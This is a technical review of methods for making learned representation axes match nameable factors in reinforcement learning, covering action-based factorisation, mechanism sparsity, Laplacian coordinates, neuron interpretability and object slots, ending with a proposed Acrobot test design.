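For a step right, the left-hand side is non-zero only for x. By the sparsity condition, the gradient on the right-hand side is non-zero for only one axis, say the first. Multiplying by J_hᵀ then gives a multiple of the first axis's derivatives with respect to x and y. This must equal the left-hand side, which has no y part, so the first axis can't depend on y. Repeating the argument gives each factor its own axis. The pairing stays the same throughout a connected region, because J_h changes continuously and stays invertible there.

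The theorem assumes sparsity and doesn't prove that training will produce it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the classifiers encourage sparsity by competing to capture what makes each action distinct. Their loss also differs slightly from the theory, and the proof doesn't account for the difference. Each classifier compares an action with all the other actions, but estimating the ratio to the no-op would require comparing it with the no-op alone. In the floor example, telling "right" from a mixture of "up" and the no-op involves y as well as x.

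The test domains don't quite satisfy the conditions either. Positions in Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey are separate grid points rather than a connected region. Also, if a step right always succeeds, the probability ratio is either zero or infinite. ACF adds noise to the representations during training, which probably makes the problem manageable in practice, but the theorem then motivates the method more than it guarantees these results.

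### Results on the grid domains

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained on 150,000 transitions per domain, with images of 32 × 32 pixels. They compared ACF with three other methods: Generalized Contrastive Learning, which comes from nonlinear ICA; Markov State Abstractions, which uses forward and inverse losses without separating factors; and Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), which looks for a sparse graph of influences. They ran each method with 50 randomly chosen settings and five seeds per setting. ACF matched axes to factors better than the other methods in all three domains.

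FourRooms was difficult for the other methods because the effect of moving forward depends on which way the agent is facing. Moving forward changes the row when the agent faces north and the column when it faces east. ACF can handle this in principle because its ratios depend on the current state.

The most detailed results come from DoorKey, where the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the two summary scores of the R² matrix, with standard deviations over five seeds.

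| Variant | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Factored energies with the losses of Markov State Abstractions | 0.486 ± 0.049 | 0.264 ± 0.034 |
| Without the policy estimate | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

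The evidence clearly supports an important role only for the forward loss, although Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every loss has one. Removing the ratio loss, which implements the central idea, lowers the diagonal score by 0.057. With five seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so it could easily be noise. Removing the inverse loss lowers the diagonal score even less and improves the off-diagonal score.

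The forward loss may matter so much because an encoder can satisfy the other two losses with very little information about the state. An encoder that stored only the remainder of the agent's column after division by 3 could still distinguish a step left, a step right and no step, but it couldn't tell apart columns with the same remainder. The forward loss requires much more information because it involves picking the true next state from a batch.

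It is less clear why the axes match the factors as well as they do without the ratio loss. The factored energies seem to help, since adding them improved on the original Markov State Abstractions. The encoder's final tanh may also contribute. It confines each axis to the range from −1 to 1, and rows and columns fill the resulting square most evenly when they run parallel to its sides. Two of the three competing methods use the same tanh, so it wouldn't explain ACF's advantage over them, but it could account for part of the score of every method that uses it. Replacing the square range with a round one would test this.

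The full method's score of 0.565 is also well short of identification. The DoorKey encoder has seven axes. If the score averages over seven factors, and the door's row and column contribute nothing, the other five average only about 0.79. The paper reports no probe that receives all the axes together, so the score could be low because the axes mix factors or because the encoder lost information. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), which trains action-conditioned world models on tasks such as Reacher and PushT, measures these separately, using the mean correlation coefficient for single axes and a nonlinear decoder for the whole representation.

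It is also uncertain how the researchers chose the settings. The paper lists the ones that gave "the best results", which suggests that the researchers used the true factors to choose them. They would need another way to choose in a new environment without labels.

### Factors without an action of their own

ACF doesn't recover the door's vertical position. The door never moves during an episode, so its position cancels from every ratio. The forward loss still encourages the encoder to represent the position, because a candidate with the door in a different place can't be the true next state, but it doesn't encourage a separate axis for it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that the agent needs to perceive the door's location but doesn't need to disentangle it. That may be fine for control, but someone trying to read the axes won't find a variable that determines where the agent has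 to go.

An agent may also need several steps to control a factor. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that agents with better control over their environment could refine the factors further.

In Taxi, a step right changes only the taxi's column t while the passenger is waiting, but it changes both t and the passenger's column c once the passenger is aboard. The coordinates t and c − t would make the step sparser during the ride, because c − t stays at zero, but t and c are sparser while the passenger is waiting. No move changes c by itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an axis for it. ACF still did better than the other methods in Taxi, and varying one of its axes changed the passenger's position in the average image.

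An action can reveal a factor without changing it. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments on an object with fixed mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the force of gravity, which depends only on m, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends only on q. The paper proves that a representation that uses as few numbers as possible for each experiment has to separate m from q. The axes (m, m + q) would fail because predicting the electric force would require both numbers.

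If the electric experiment is available only in combination with the gravity one, (m, m + q) becomes acceptable, and only m is identified. Identifying q requires an experiment whose outcome depends on q alone. In DoorKey, trying to open the door gives some information about where the door is, but the outcome also depends on the agent's position and whether it has the key, so this approach would require other experiments there.

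Acrobot presents a more basic problem for ACF. Its single torque changes both angular velocities, so neither velocity has its own action, and the torque affects the angles only through the velocities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though zero torque is a natural no-op.

### Learning which actions affect what

Actions that each affect several factors can still identify those factors if their effects overlap in the right way. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) trains a variational autoencoder together with two graphs. One graph records which actions affect which axes, and the other records how axes affect one another and themselves at later times. The objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises each connection in the graphs. Rotating the axes often adds connections, as in the floor example, so the penalty favours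 unmixed axes.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) show in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* exactly which factors can remain mixed. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects and the learned graph is as sparse as the true one, the axis for factor i can contain factor j only if every action that affects i also affects j. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues describe their theorem as a special case of results like this.

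For example, suppose there are three factors and three actions, and each action affects a different pair of factors. Each factor then responds to a different pair of actions. All three factors are identified, although no action affects only one of them. In another example, an agent sees a tree, a robot and a ball, and its only action drives the robot. One axis must then represent the robot's position alone, but the other two may mix all three positions.

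The same rule helps explain why DMS, which implements the 2021 method, struggled to converge in FourRooms. DMS uses one graph for all states. Moving forward affects the row in some states and the column in others, so the graph must connect that action to both. The same is true of the other moves, so the row and column are connected to exactly the same actions and can stay mixed. ACF has an advantage in this domain because it needs effects to be sparse only within each state.

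DMS handles factors that no action controls better than ACF does, because it can also use the graph of influences over time. If every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other in both directions, DMS can identify all of them from that graph without any actions. The tree, robot and ball satisfy this condition as long as the ball doesn't influence the robot. If the robot starts following the ball, those two can stay mixed. In DoorKey, DMS partly recovered the door's position, which ACF missed, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to DMS's use of these dependencies.

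The 2021 experiments used simulated data with ten factors, which a random neural network turned into 20 observed numbers. Most competing methods had a high R² for linear probes but a low mean correlation coefficient, so they recovered the factors without separating them. Penalising connections brought the axes much closer to single factors. Lachapelle and colleagues chose the penalty's strength without using the true factors, which makes this result more relevant to unlabelled environments. The penalty still helped, though by less, in most tests that violated the theory's assumptions.

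### Adding reward

None of ACF's losses includes a reward. If the agent could switch a lamp on and off, the losses would favor giving the lamp an axis even if it never affected the reward, while a value network could leave it out. Adding ACF's losses to an agent with two axes couldn't make those axes identify more than two factors. The experiments measure how well axes match factors and don't include an agent that learns a value function from those axes. They show that actions can make axes more meaningful, but not that a value manifold would keep this structure.

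*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) also takes reward into account when separating content. It starts with a pretrained world model that compresses each video frame into 4,096 numbers, then re-encodes these into four groups of 1,024, according to whether the content is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward. This classification comes from earlier work, including *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), which criticises previous methods for not guaranteeing that they recover the true variables. In DoorKey, the door's position would belong to the group for content that is uncontrollable but relevant to reward.

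Only the encoders of the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed the reward predictor. All four groups together must reconstruct the original 4,096 numbers. Jha and colleagues then fine-tune the world model to predict the new representation and use it for planning. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert:

| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
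|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 variants with a new background, object or maze | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Fine-tuning without the four groups gave 0.167 on the first set of tasks, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement there. The gain on the variants comes entirely from the three tasks with a new background or object. In all three new mazes, CausalDreamer did worse than the pretrained model.

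To test the split by reward, Jha and colleagues changed only the background in two tasks. The reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the resulting change in one task and 74% in the other, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original representation. This is good evidence that the reward-relevant groups are less sensitive to the background. The reward-irrelevant groups may still contain something that affects reward, because no loss penalises them for it.

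The evidence for the split by controllability is much weaker. Every encoder receives the whole frame, which already shows what the action did, so withholding the action from a group of encoders doesn't keep controllable content out of that group. No loss requires the controllable groups to contain the action's effects, and Jha and colleagues say they didn't evaluate whether those groups do. ACF's ratio depends directly on how an action changes the next state, which is a stronger constraint than choosing which encoders receive the action.

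Training still does not determine the axes within a group. The reconstruction network and the reward predictor can both undo a rotation of the 1,024 numbers, so a group labelled "controllable and relevant to reward" could mix an arm's position and an object's position across all its axes.

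## Many tasks, object slots and other constraints on the axes

Besides using information about actions, researchers can narrow down the axes by training a network on many tasks, requiring coordinates that change slowly over time, restricting how factors affect the observation, or dividing the representation into objects. Some of these constraints make factors linearly decodable but leave them mixed across the axes. Others make the axes unique, so that every training run produces the same ones, but those axes may still not match any factor we would name.

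### Many questions about the same factors

Vafidis and colleagues trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about the same hidden factors. The factors form a vector x of D numbers, and question i asks whether

cᵢ · x > bᵢ

where cᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1 and bᵢ is a threshold. At each time step, the network receives x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every factor. An unknown function scrambles these numbers first, but it never maps two inputs to the same output. The network then outputs the probability that each answer is yes.

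The probabilities contain more information than the answers. If μ is the average of t unscrambled observations, the correct probability for question i is Φ((cᵢ · μ − bᵢ)√t / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can invert this formula to find how far μ lies from the question's boundary, so two probabilities can locate μ in the plane. Suppose σ = 0.2 and t = 4, so σ/√t = 0.1. If the probability that x₁ exceeds 0.1 is 0.84, then μ is 0.1 beyond the boundary, so μ₁ = 0.2. If the probability that x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0 is 0.5, then μ lies exactly on that boundary, so μ₂ = −0.2.

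The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the network outputs the correct probabilities, that there are at least D questions whose directions span the D-dimensional space, and that the noise σ is above zero. The network's internal state must then contain μ. Parallel boundaries would not be enough because they give distances along only one direction. The noise is necessary because without it every correct probability is 0 or 1, which gives the side of the boundary but not the distance from it.

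The theorem also states that μ is linearly decodable if the output function resembles a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1). A sigmoid is very close to a rescaled Φ, so the two nearly cancel, and the weighted sums that enter the sigmoid are nearly linear in μ. This step assumes that the head has no hidden layers between the internal state and the sigmoid. Hidden layers could undo a bend in the representation, leaving only the weaker conclusion that some function can recover μ.

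Finally, when there are many more random questions than factors, the directions that represent different factors are nearly perpendicular. This is because each factor's direction is essentially the list of its weights in all the questions, and long random lists are nearly perpendicular. But the directions for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are nearly perpendicular too, because random questions are distributed the same way in all directions. So even a perfectly perpendicular linear code doesn't identify the original factors.

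In the experiments, a fixed random network scrambled the factors, and recurrent networks answered each question after 20 noisy observations. With D = 2, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median R² over five networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder had seen all four quadrants. Performance was poor with fewer questions than factors and improved once there were at least as many. GPT-2 transformers trained on the same problem did almost perfectly once the number of questions reached the number of factors, and their factor directions were already close to perpendicular. The recurrent networks needed many more questions before their factor directions became close to perpendicular.

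More noise during training also improved generalisation. Networks trained on 3 questions with extra noise generalised as well as those trained on 12 with the usual amount, although the extra noise made them less accurate on the questions themselves. Without noise, the recurrent networks did not form the flat sheet of stable states on which they otherwise stored their estimate of the two factors.

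In both architectures, individual units responded to x₁ and x₂ together. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that scores such as DCI, which measure whether each unit encodes a single factor, can miss the structure of a network that generalises well. The result also means that even near-optimal performance on 24 tasks isn't enough to align a factor with an axis of a plot.

### Tasks that each need only a few factors

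A different assumption about the tasks does fix the axes. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each task depends on only a few factors, and that different tasks depend on different ones. The tasks share one encoder, and each has its own linear head.

They first prove that ordinary training can't distinguish the true factors from any invertible linear mixture of them, because the best heads for the mixture undo it and make identical predictions. They then require each head to use no more features than the true task does. Suppose one task predicts factor a and another predicts factor b. Each head needs one non-zero weight if the axes are a and b, but two, which exceeds the limit, if the axes are a + b and a − b.

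According to their theorem, the best encoder under this limit recovers each factor on its own axis, up to order and scale. Unlike many theorems of this type, it allows the factors to depend on each other, but it assumes infinitely many tasks whose weights vary enough. The variation matters because the tasks determine which quantities count as factors in this setting. If the only two tasks were to predict a + b and a − b, sparse heads would favour those quantities as axes, since each task would need just one of them.

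Multi-task training can raise axis scores even without sparse heads. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) took three image datasets with known factors and generated ten regression tasks for each dataset by passing the factors through random neural networks. Networks with a shared encoder and a separate head for each task typically scored much higher on DCI, MIG and two similar measures than untrained networks or networks trained on one task. Networks with a single ten-output head scored lower than those with separate heads but still higher than those trained on one task.

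These heads had several layers, so they could have undone a rotation, and nothing in the loss favoured aligned axes. The scores may have risen largely because the encoders kept more information. A single-task encoder can discard any factor its task doesn't need, and a discarded factor lowers MIG however the axes are oriented. The reconstructed images support this explanation, because decoders trained on the multi-task encoders reproduced the originals closely, while those trained on single-task encoders did very poorly.

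### Why one value function is too few tasks

None of these papers trains a value function, so this paragraph is an inference from them. A network that predicts only V has a single output, which would give one equation for D unknowns even if V were linear in the factors. A DQN agent has one output per action, three for Acrobot and two for CartPole, but both environments have four underlying variables. Counting outputs is only a rough guide, because values are rarely linear in the factors and the theorem about questions doesn't cover them.

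Values for several goals would provide more. Imagine an agent on an open floor whose value for a goal at distance d is γᵈ, so that the value reveals the distance. With one goal, every position on a circle has the same value. A second goal reduces the candidates to two mirror-image positions, and a third that isn't in line with the others leaves only one. For goals at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), an agent at (1, 2) has squared distances of 5, 13 and 5, from which we can calculate

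x = (5 − 13 + 16) / 8 = 1,  y = (5 − 5 + 16) / 8 = 2

An accurate value network for all three goals would therefore have to represent the position. But computing the position from the values requires logarithms and squares, so the position need not be linearly decodable, and neither axis need be x or y.

### Coordinates that change as slowly as possible

Another approach ignores reward and builds the axes from the transitions alone. We treat each state as a node of a graph and link two states with an edge if the agent can step between them. Suppose a coordinate u assigns a number u(s) to every state. Its total variation along the edges is

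Σ (u(s) − u(s′))², summed over all edges

The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the edge weights and D is diagonal and holds the total weight at each node. For edges of weight 1, the sum above equals u·Lu. An eigenvector u of L satisfies Lu = λu. If we scale u to length 1, its eigenvalue λ is its total variation.

The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number. Each later eigenvector changes as slowly as possible while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The Laplacian representation of a state lists that state's entries in the first few eigenvectors. It is smooth by construction, because linked states get similar numbers. States that are many steps apart tend to be far apart in the representation, which makes it useful for guiding exploration.

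Computing eigenvectors directly is impractical when there are many states. *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) therefore uses an objective that a neural network can minimise from sampled transitions. The network outputs d coordinates f₁, …, f_d, and the loss adds up their squared changes from one state to the next. A penalty keeps the coordinates perpendicular and of length 1.

This objective has the same symmetry as a value network with a bottleneck. The sum of squared changes is the squared distance between f(s) and f(s′), which rotation doesn't change, and rotated coordinates are still perpendicular. In *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested mazes and rooms with d = 10 and measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.31 between the learned coordinates and the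 true eigenvectors. A uniformly random rotation in ten dimensions would average about 0.26, so the learned orientation seems to be almost entirely random.

The fix gives each coordinate a different weight, from d for the first down to 1 for the last. Suppose the two smallest eigenvalues were 1 and 2. Without weights, the loss is 3 for every orientation. With weights of 2 and 1, it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for the true eigenvectors, 4.5 after they are rotated by 45°, and 5 if they are swapped. The weighting raised the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.99.

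The orientation affected how useful the coordinates were. Wang and colleagues trained agents to move towards the high or low end of each coordinate. With the true eigenvectors, some agents crossed the map and others explored nearby. The unweighted method produced only short trips.

Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) found in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* that this repair can fail. The weights guarantee the right answer if the coordinates are exactly perpendicular, but training a neural network only penalizes violations of this condition, so it can settle on a mixture of the eigenvectors. The best penalty strength also differs between environments, and researchers had tuned it by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which they wouldn't have in a new environment.

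The ALLO method uses no weights. Each coordinate minimises its own variation while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The constraint between two coordinates adjusts only the later one, so the first coordinate trains independently of the rest. All the coordinates train at the same time. Additional variables enforce the constraints exactly and converge to multiples of the eigenvalues. Gomez and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only stable outcome (up to sign), provided no eigenvalue is repeated.

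They tested 12 grid environments with 60 seeds each. The table shows the average similarity to the true eigenvectors for six of these environments when the network received the agent's coordinates.

| Environment | Weighted objective | ALLO |
|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| GridMaze-9 | 0.376 | 0.999 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.762 | 0.992 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.907 | 0.997 |
| GridRoom-1 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
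| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.833 | 0.841 |

ALLO came close to the true eigenvectors in every environment except GridRoomSym-4. It was less reliable with images, where it succeeded fully in only 6 of the 12 environments. In some runs the network's output collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues suspect the cause was reusing the same settings with a different architecture. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) still builds on ALLO and describes it as needing little tuning.

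### A square room and a nearly square one

The condition about repeated eigenvalues has a simple geometric meaning. Take an empty room of 10 × 10 cells, where neighbouring cells share an edge of weight 1. The slowest coordinate that depends only on the column i (from 1 to 10) is proportional to

cos( π(i − ½) / 10 )

and its eigenvalue is 2 − 2cos(π/10), or 0.0979. The slowest coordinate that depends only on the row has the same formula and therefore the same eigenvalue. Any rotation of these two coordinates also has an eigenvalue of 0.0979 on both axes. Axes that run along the diagonals of the room are exactly as good as axes that run along the walls, so even a perfect method can't choose between them.

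Removing one row leaves a room with ten columns and nine rows. The eigenvalue for columns is still 0.0979, but the one for rows rises to 2 − 2cos(π/9), or 0.1206. The first axis must therefore follow the columns and the second must follow the rows. The first axis falls steadily from one wall to the other, so its value identifies the column, and even a linear probe can predict the column from it with an R² of about 0.99.

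A single row of cells thus determines whether the axes are arbitrary or correspond to column and row. In practice the change is more gradual, because the proof by Gomez and colleagues implies that the pull towards the correct orientation is proportional to the gap between the eigenvalues. If the gap is very small, training may take too long to reach that orientation.

Several of GridRoomSym-4's eigenvalues are repeated, and four of them lie between 0.4502 and 0.4512. This could explain its poor result, for which the researchers give no cause. But GridRoom-1, a single room, also has repeated eigenvalues and scored 0.99. A repeated eigenvalue has no unique true eigenvector to compare with, so the score in these environments depends on which reference vectors the researchers used.

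### Unique axes that are neither x nor y

In the nearly square room, the slowest coordinates happen to be the ones we would have named, but walls can change this. When narrow doors connect several rooms, the agent moves freely within a room but rarely leaves it, so the slowest coordinates are nearly constant within each room and change mainly at the doors. The eigenvalues of GridRoom-4 fit this pattern. After 0, they are 0.0490, 0.0576 and 0.1122, followed by a jump to 0.3905, which gives three slow coordinates, just enough to tell four rooms apart.

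To see what such axes could mean, we can shrink each room to a single node. Four rooms then form a ring, north-west to north-east to south-east to south-west and back. Suppose the two doors of the north-west room have weight 1 and the other two have weight 2, because the agent passes through them twice as often. The two slowest coordinates, up to scale, are:

| | North-west | North-east | South-east | South-west | Eigenvalue |
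|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | −4.56 | 1 | 2.56 | 1 | 2.44 |
| Second axis | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The eigenvalues differ, so these axes are unique, and every successful training run would find them up to sign. But the first axis mostly separates the poorly connected room from the rest, and the second contrasts the north-east room with the south-west one. If the agent spends equal time in each room, the first axis predicts both whether it is in the east and whether it is in the north with an R² of 0.43, and the second predicts each with an R² of 0.50. By the scores used for x and y, both axes mix east-west and north-south position almost evenly.

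Someone could reasonably call the first axis "access to the north-west room", and that coordinate might be more useful for planning than a column number. But this meaning comes from the dynamics and from the policy that collected the data, since different behaviour would change the weights of the doors. The FourRooms task also includes the agent's orientation, which is unlikely to appear on the first few axes. Turning takes a single step, so any coordinate that depends on orientation changes quickly.

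### Factors that push the observation in perpendicular directions

Instead of the transitions, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, constrain the function f that turns factors into observations. A small change in factor i moves the observation in the direction ∂f/∂zᵢ. Their first condition is that these directions are perpendicular for different factors at every point:

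∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j

This means the columns of the Jacobian, the matrix of f's partial derivatives, are orthogonal. A further technical condition rules out some structure that appears only when several factors change together.

Requiring the axes to be perpendicular doesn't determine them uniquely. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, which can be described by its coordinates (x, y) or by its distance r from a central point and its angle θ around that point. Increasing r moves the ball straight outwards and increasing θ moves it sideways around the centre, so these two directions are also perpendicular.

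Their second condition requires every combination of factor values to be possible in principle, although some may be rare. On a square field, any x can occur with any y, but the largest possible r is 41% greater towards a corner than towards the middle of a side, so the condition selects x and y. Together, the two conditions identify the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each one, even when the factors are statistically dependent. They also rule out the swirled square from earlier, which allows every combination of coordinates but shears nearby points, so its directions aren't perpendicular.

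Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. They trained 720 invertible networks, half of them with a penalty for directions that weren't perpendicular. All the networks fitted the data about equally well, but the ones without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was close to perfect in many cases, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones.

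The reverse experiment used variational autoencoders, which tend to make factors perpendicular because of how they add noise. Replacing that noise with a more flexible version removed the tendency. On images of coloured 3D shapes, the average DCI disentanglement score over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The original models varied a lot from seed to seed, but the score also fell on a second set of images, from 0.19 to 0.10. This is good evidence that the perpendicular bias, and not just the preference for independent axes, helps these models find factors.

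Acrobot's observation satisfies the first condition exactly. Each angle affects only its own sine and cosine, and each angular velocity has its own entry, so changes in the four variables move the observation in perpendicular directions. An image of the arm probably wouldn't satisfy it, because turning either joint moves the second link, so the two changes affect some of the same pixels. The second condition fails when a trained agent repeats nearly the same swing, because the agent never visits most combinations of angles and velocities.

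The larger obstacle is that these results apply to representations from which the observation can be reconstructed. A value network that merges states has no function from h back to the observation, so there are no directions to make perpendicular. Using this constraint would require a reconstruction loss and enough axes to hold all the factors.

### Are single neurons meaningful?

All these methods add something to the training or the data. Some interpretability researchers argue that ordinary networks already have meaningful axes, namely their neurons. Most of the evidence comes from neurons in the hidden layers of language models' MLP blocks, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Because of this function, these layers lack the rotation symmetry of a linear bottleneck, which is a reason to expect their neurons to differ from other directions in the layer.

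For several years, many researchers believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained additional models called sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's computation through its neurons takes no more units than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder's features.

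In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure, but that project used an older model and weaker tools.

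Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more direct tests in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text.

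*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron can still have a consistent effect in contexts that have little in common. For example, one neuron promotes the name John both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a gospel.

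The evidence on sparsity is less clear for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function, but it means that a reader would have to examine a very large number of neurons to explain one prediction.

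Even if the optimistic view is right, a neuron can have one function and still respond to more than one factor. The recurrent networks trained by Vafidis and colleagues apply a ReLU to each unit, and only about 10% of the units are active at a time, yet the units respond to both factors. A neuron that fires only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low has a function that can be described in one sentence, but an axis score would classify it as mixed.

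The random projection in Todorov and Sabatelli's Acrobot agent would hide such neurons because it mixes 128 units into each axis. If the units varied independently and by equal amounts, the average unit would account for 0.8% of an axis's variance, and even the largest contribution would typically be about 6%. We would therefore learn very little about the axis from a description of any one unit.

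The columns of the projection B can be perpendicular without being random. If they were (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), each axis would be a single unit. That alone wouldn't make the unit special, because the layer just before B is linear in the version of the agent that the proof covers. The network would also need a nonlinear function on each axis. Comparing this design with a random projection over several seeds would take little compute, and would test whether the findings about neurons extend to small value networks. Without that test, an uninterpretable bottleneck is weak evidence about the neurons in the layers before it.

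### Slots for objects

Todorov and Sabatelli suggested looking for meaningful manifolds in object-centred networks. These networks divide the representation into several vectors of equal length, called slots, and each slot is meant to describe one object.

In slot attention, a common design, the encoder first computes a feature vector for every location in the image. Each location's attention is then divided among the slots according to how well its features match them. The shares add up to 1, so the slots compete for each location, and a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Each slot is updated using an average of the features weighted by its shares, and the process repeats a few times. A decoder then produces an image from each slot and combines these images, and the whole network is trained to reproduce the original. Because the slots start from random values, which slot represents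 which object is arbitrary and can change from one frame to the next.

This arrangement removes much of the freedom to mix axes, but not all of it. Suppose a scene contains a player and a car, each with a horizontal and a vertical position. Rotating an ordinary four-axis representation involves six independent angles, and most rotations mix the player's position with the car's. Two slots of two numbers each keep the player and the car separate. If the same network computes and reads every slot, it must also apply the same rotation to each one, which leaves a single free angle. That rotation can still make both axes of the car's slot mix its horizontal and vertical position. The slot's coordinates could also be bent, since a flexible decoder could undo the bend.

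Slots therefore give meaning to groups of axes. A reader could find the two numbers that describe the car and change when it moves, but would need another constraint to tell which one is the column. Training on actions could provide that constraint for an object the agent controls directly. The agent's actions don't affect the cars in Freeway, so the constraint would have to come from somewhere else, such as the fact that the cars move only sideways.

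What the slots represent also depends on the training loss. Without reconstruction, a value loss would let the network leave a slot empty or put two objects in one slot. Some information that matters for value also depends on more than one object. In Taxi, the distance from the taxi to the passenger depends on two slots, so the head has to compute it. If we plotted the head's internal features instead of the slots, we would again have to work out what each axis represents.

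## A complete test on Acrobot, step by step

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the axes of an Acrobot value agent correspond to quantities we can name, and the closest work uses other networks. *Behavior-Inspired Neural Networks for Relational Inference* (2024) plots the numbers a network learns for each bob of a double pendulum next to that bob's position and velocity. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) colours PCA plots of a robot world model by quantities such as the height of a block. *I Act Therefore I Am* scores single axes of a world model and reports that its method recovers individual state variables substantially better on visual benchmarks. Its theorem guarantees identification only if there are at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, where d is the number of variables. Acrobot has four variables, so it would need nine such actions, but it has only three actions.

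The rest of this section therefore describes a test design and reports no results. The thresholds are choices, and a researcher should fix them before training anything.

### Seven candidates

The vocabulary consists of the four raw variables and three derived ones. The last two columns of the table show how each candidate changes when we mirror the arm (negate all four raw variables) and when we reverse both velocities without changing the angles.

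| Candidate | Definition | Mirrored | Velocities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First angle | θ₁, entered as cosine and sine | Changes sign | Same |
| Second angle | θ₂, entered as cosine and sine | Changes sign | Same |
| First angular velocity | θ̇₁ | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Second angular velocity | θ̇₂ | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Tip height | −cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) | Same | Same |
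| Total energy | E, given below | Same | Same |
| Steps to the goal | Count from running the greedy agent | Same, if the agent plays optimally | Usually changes |

The list includes the number of steps to the goal as a control. As in Mountain Car, each step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of -1, according to the Farama Foundation, so for a greedy agent this number is the true value on another scale.

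### Energy

Dann (2020) gives the simulator's constants in its source code. Both links have length 1, mass 1 and moment of inertia 1, each centre of mass is halfway along its link, and gravity is 9.8. These constants and the equations of motion give

E = ½(3.5 + cos θ₂)θ̇₁² + (1.25 + 0.5 cos θ₂)θ̇₁θ̇₂ + 0.625θ̇₂² − 14.7 cos θ₁ − 4.9 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

The terms with velocities are kinetic energy and the last two are potential energy. It is easy to copy a version from a textbook that doesn't match this simulator. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, notes that sources differ on whether they measure a link's inertia about its centre of mass, as this simulator does. Some also measure angles from the horizontal. A quick check is to run the simulator with zero torque. E should stay nearly constant at moderate speeds, unless the option that reproduces the original 1996 paper's equations is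 on, because those equations are missing a term.

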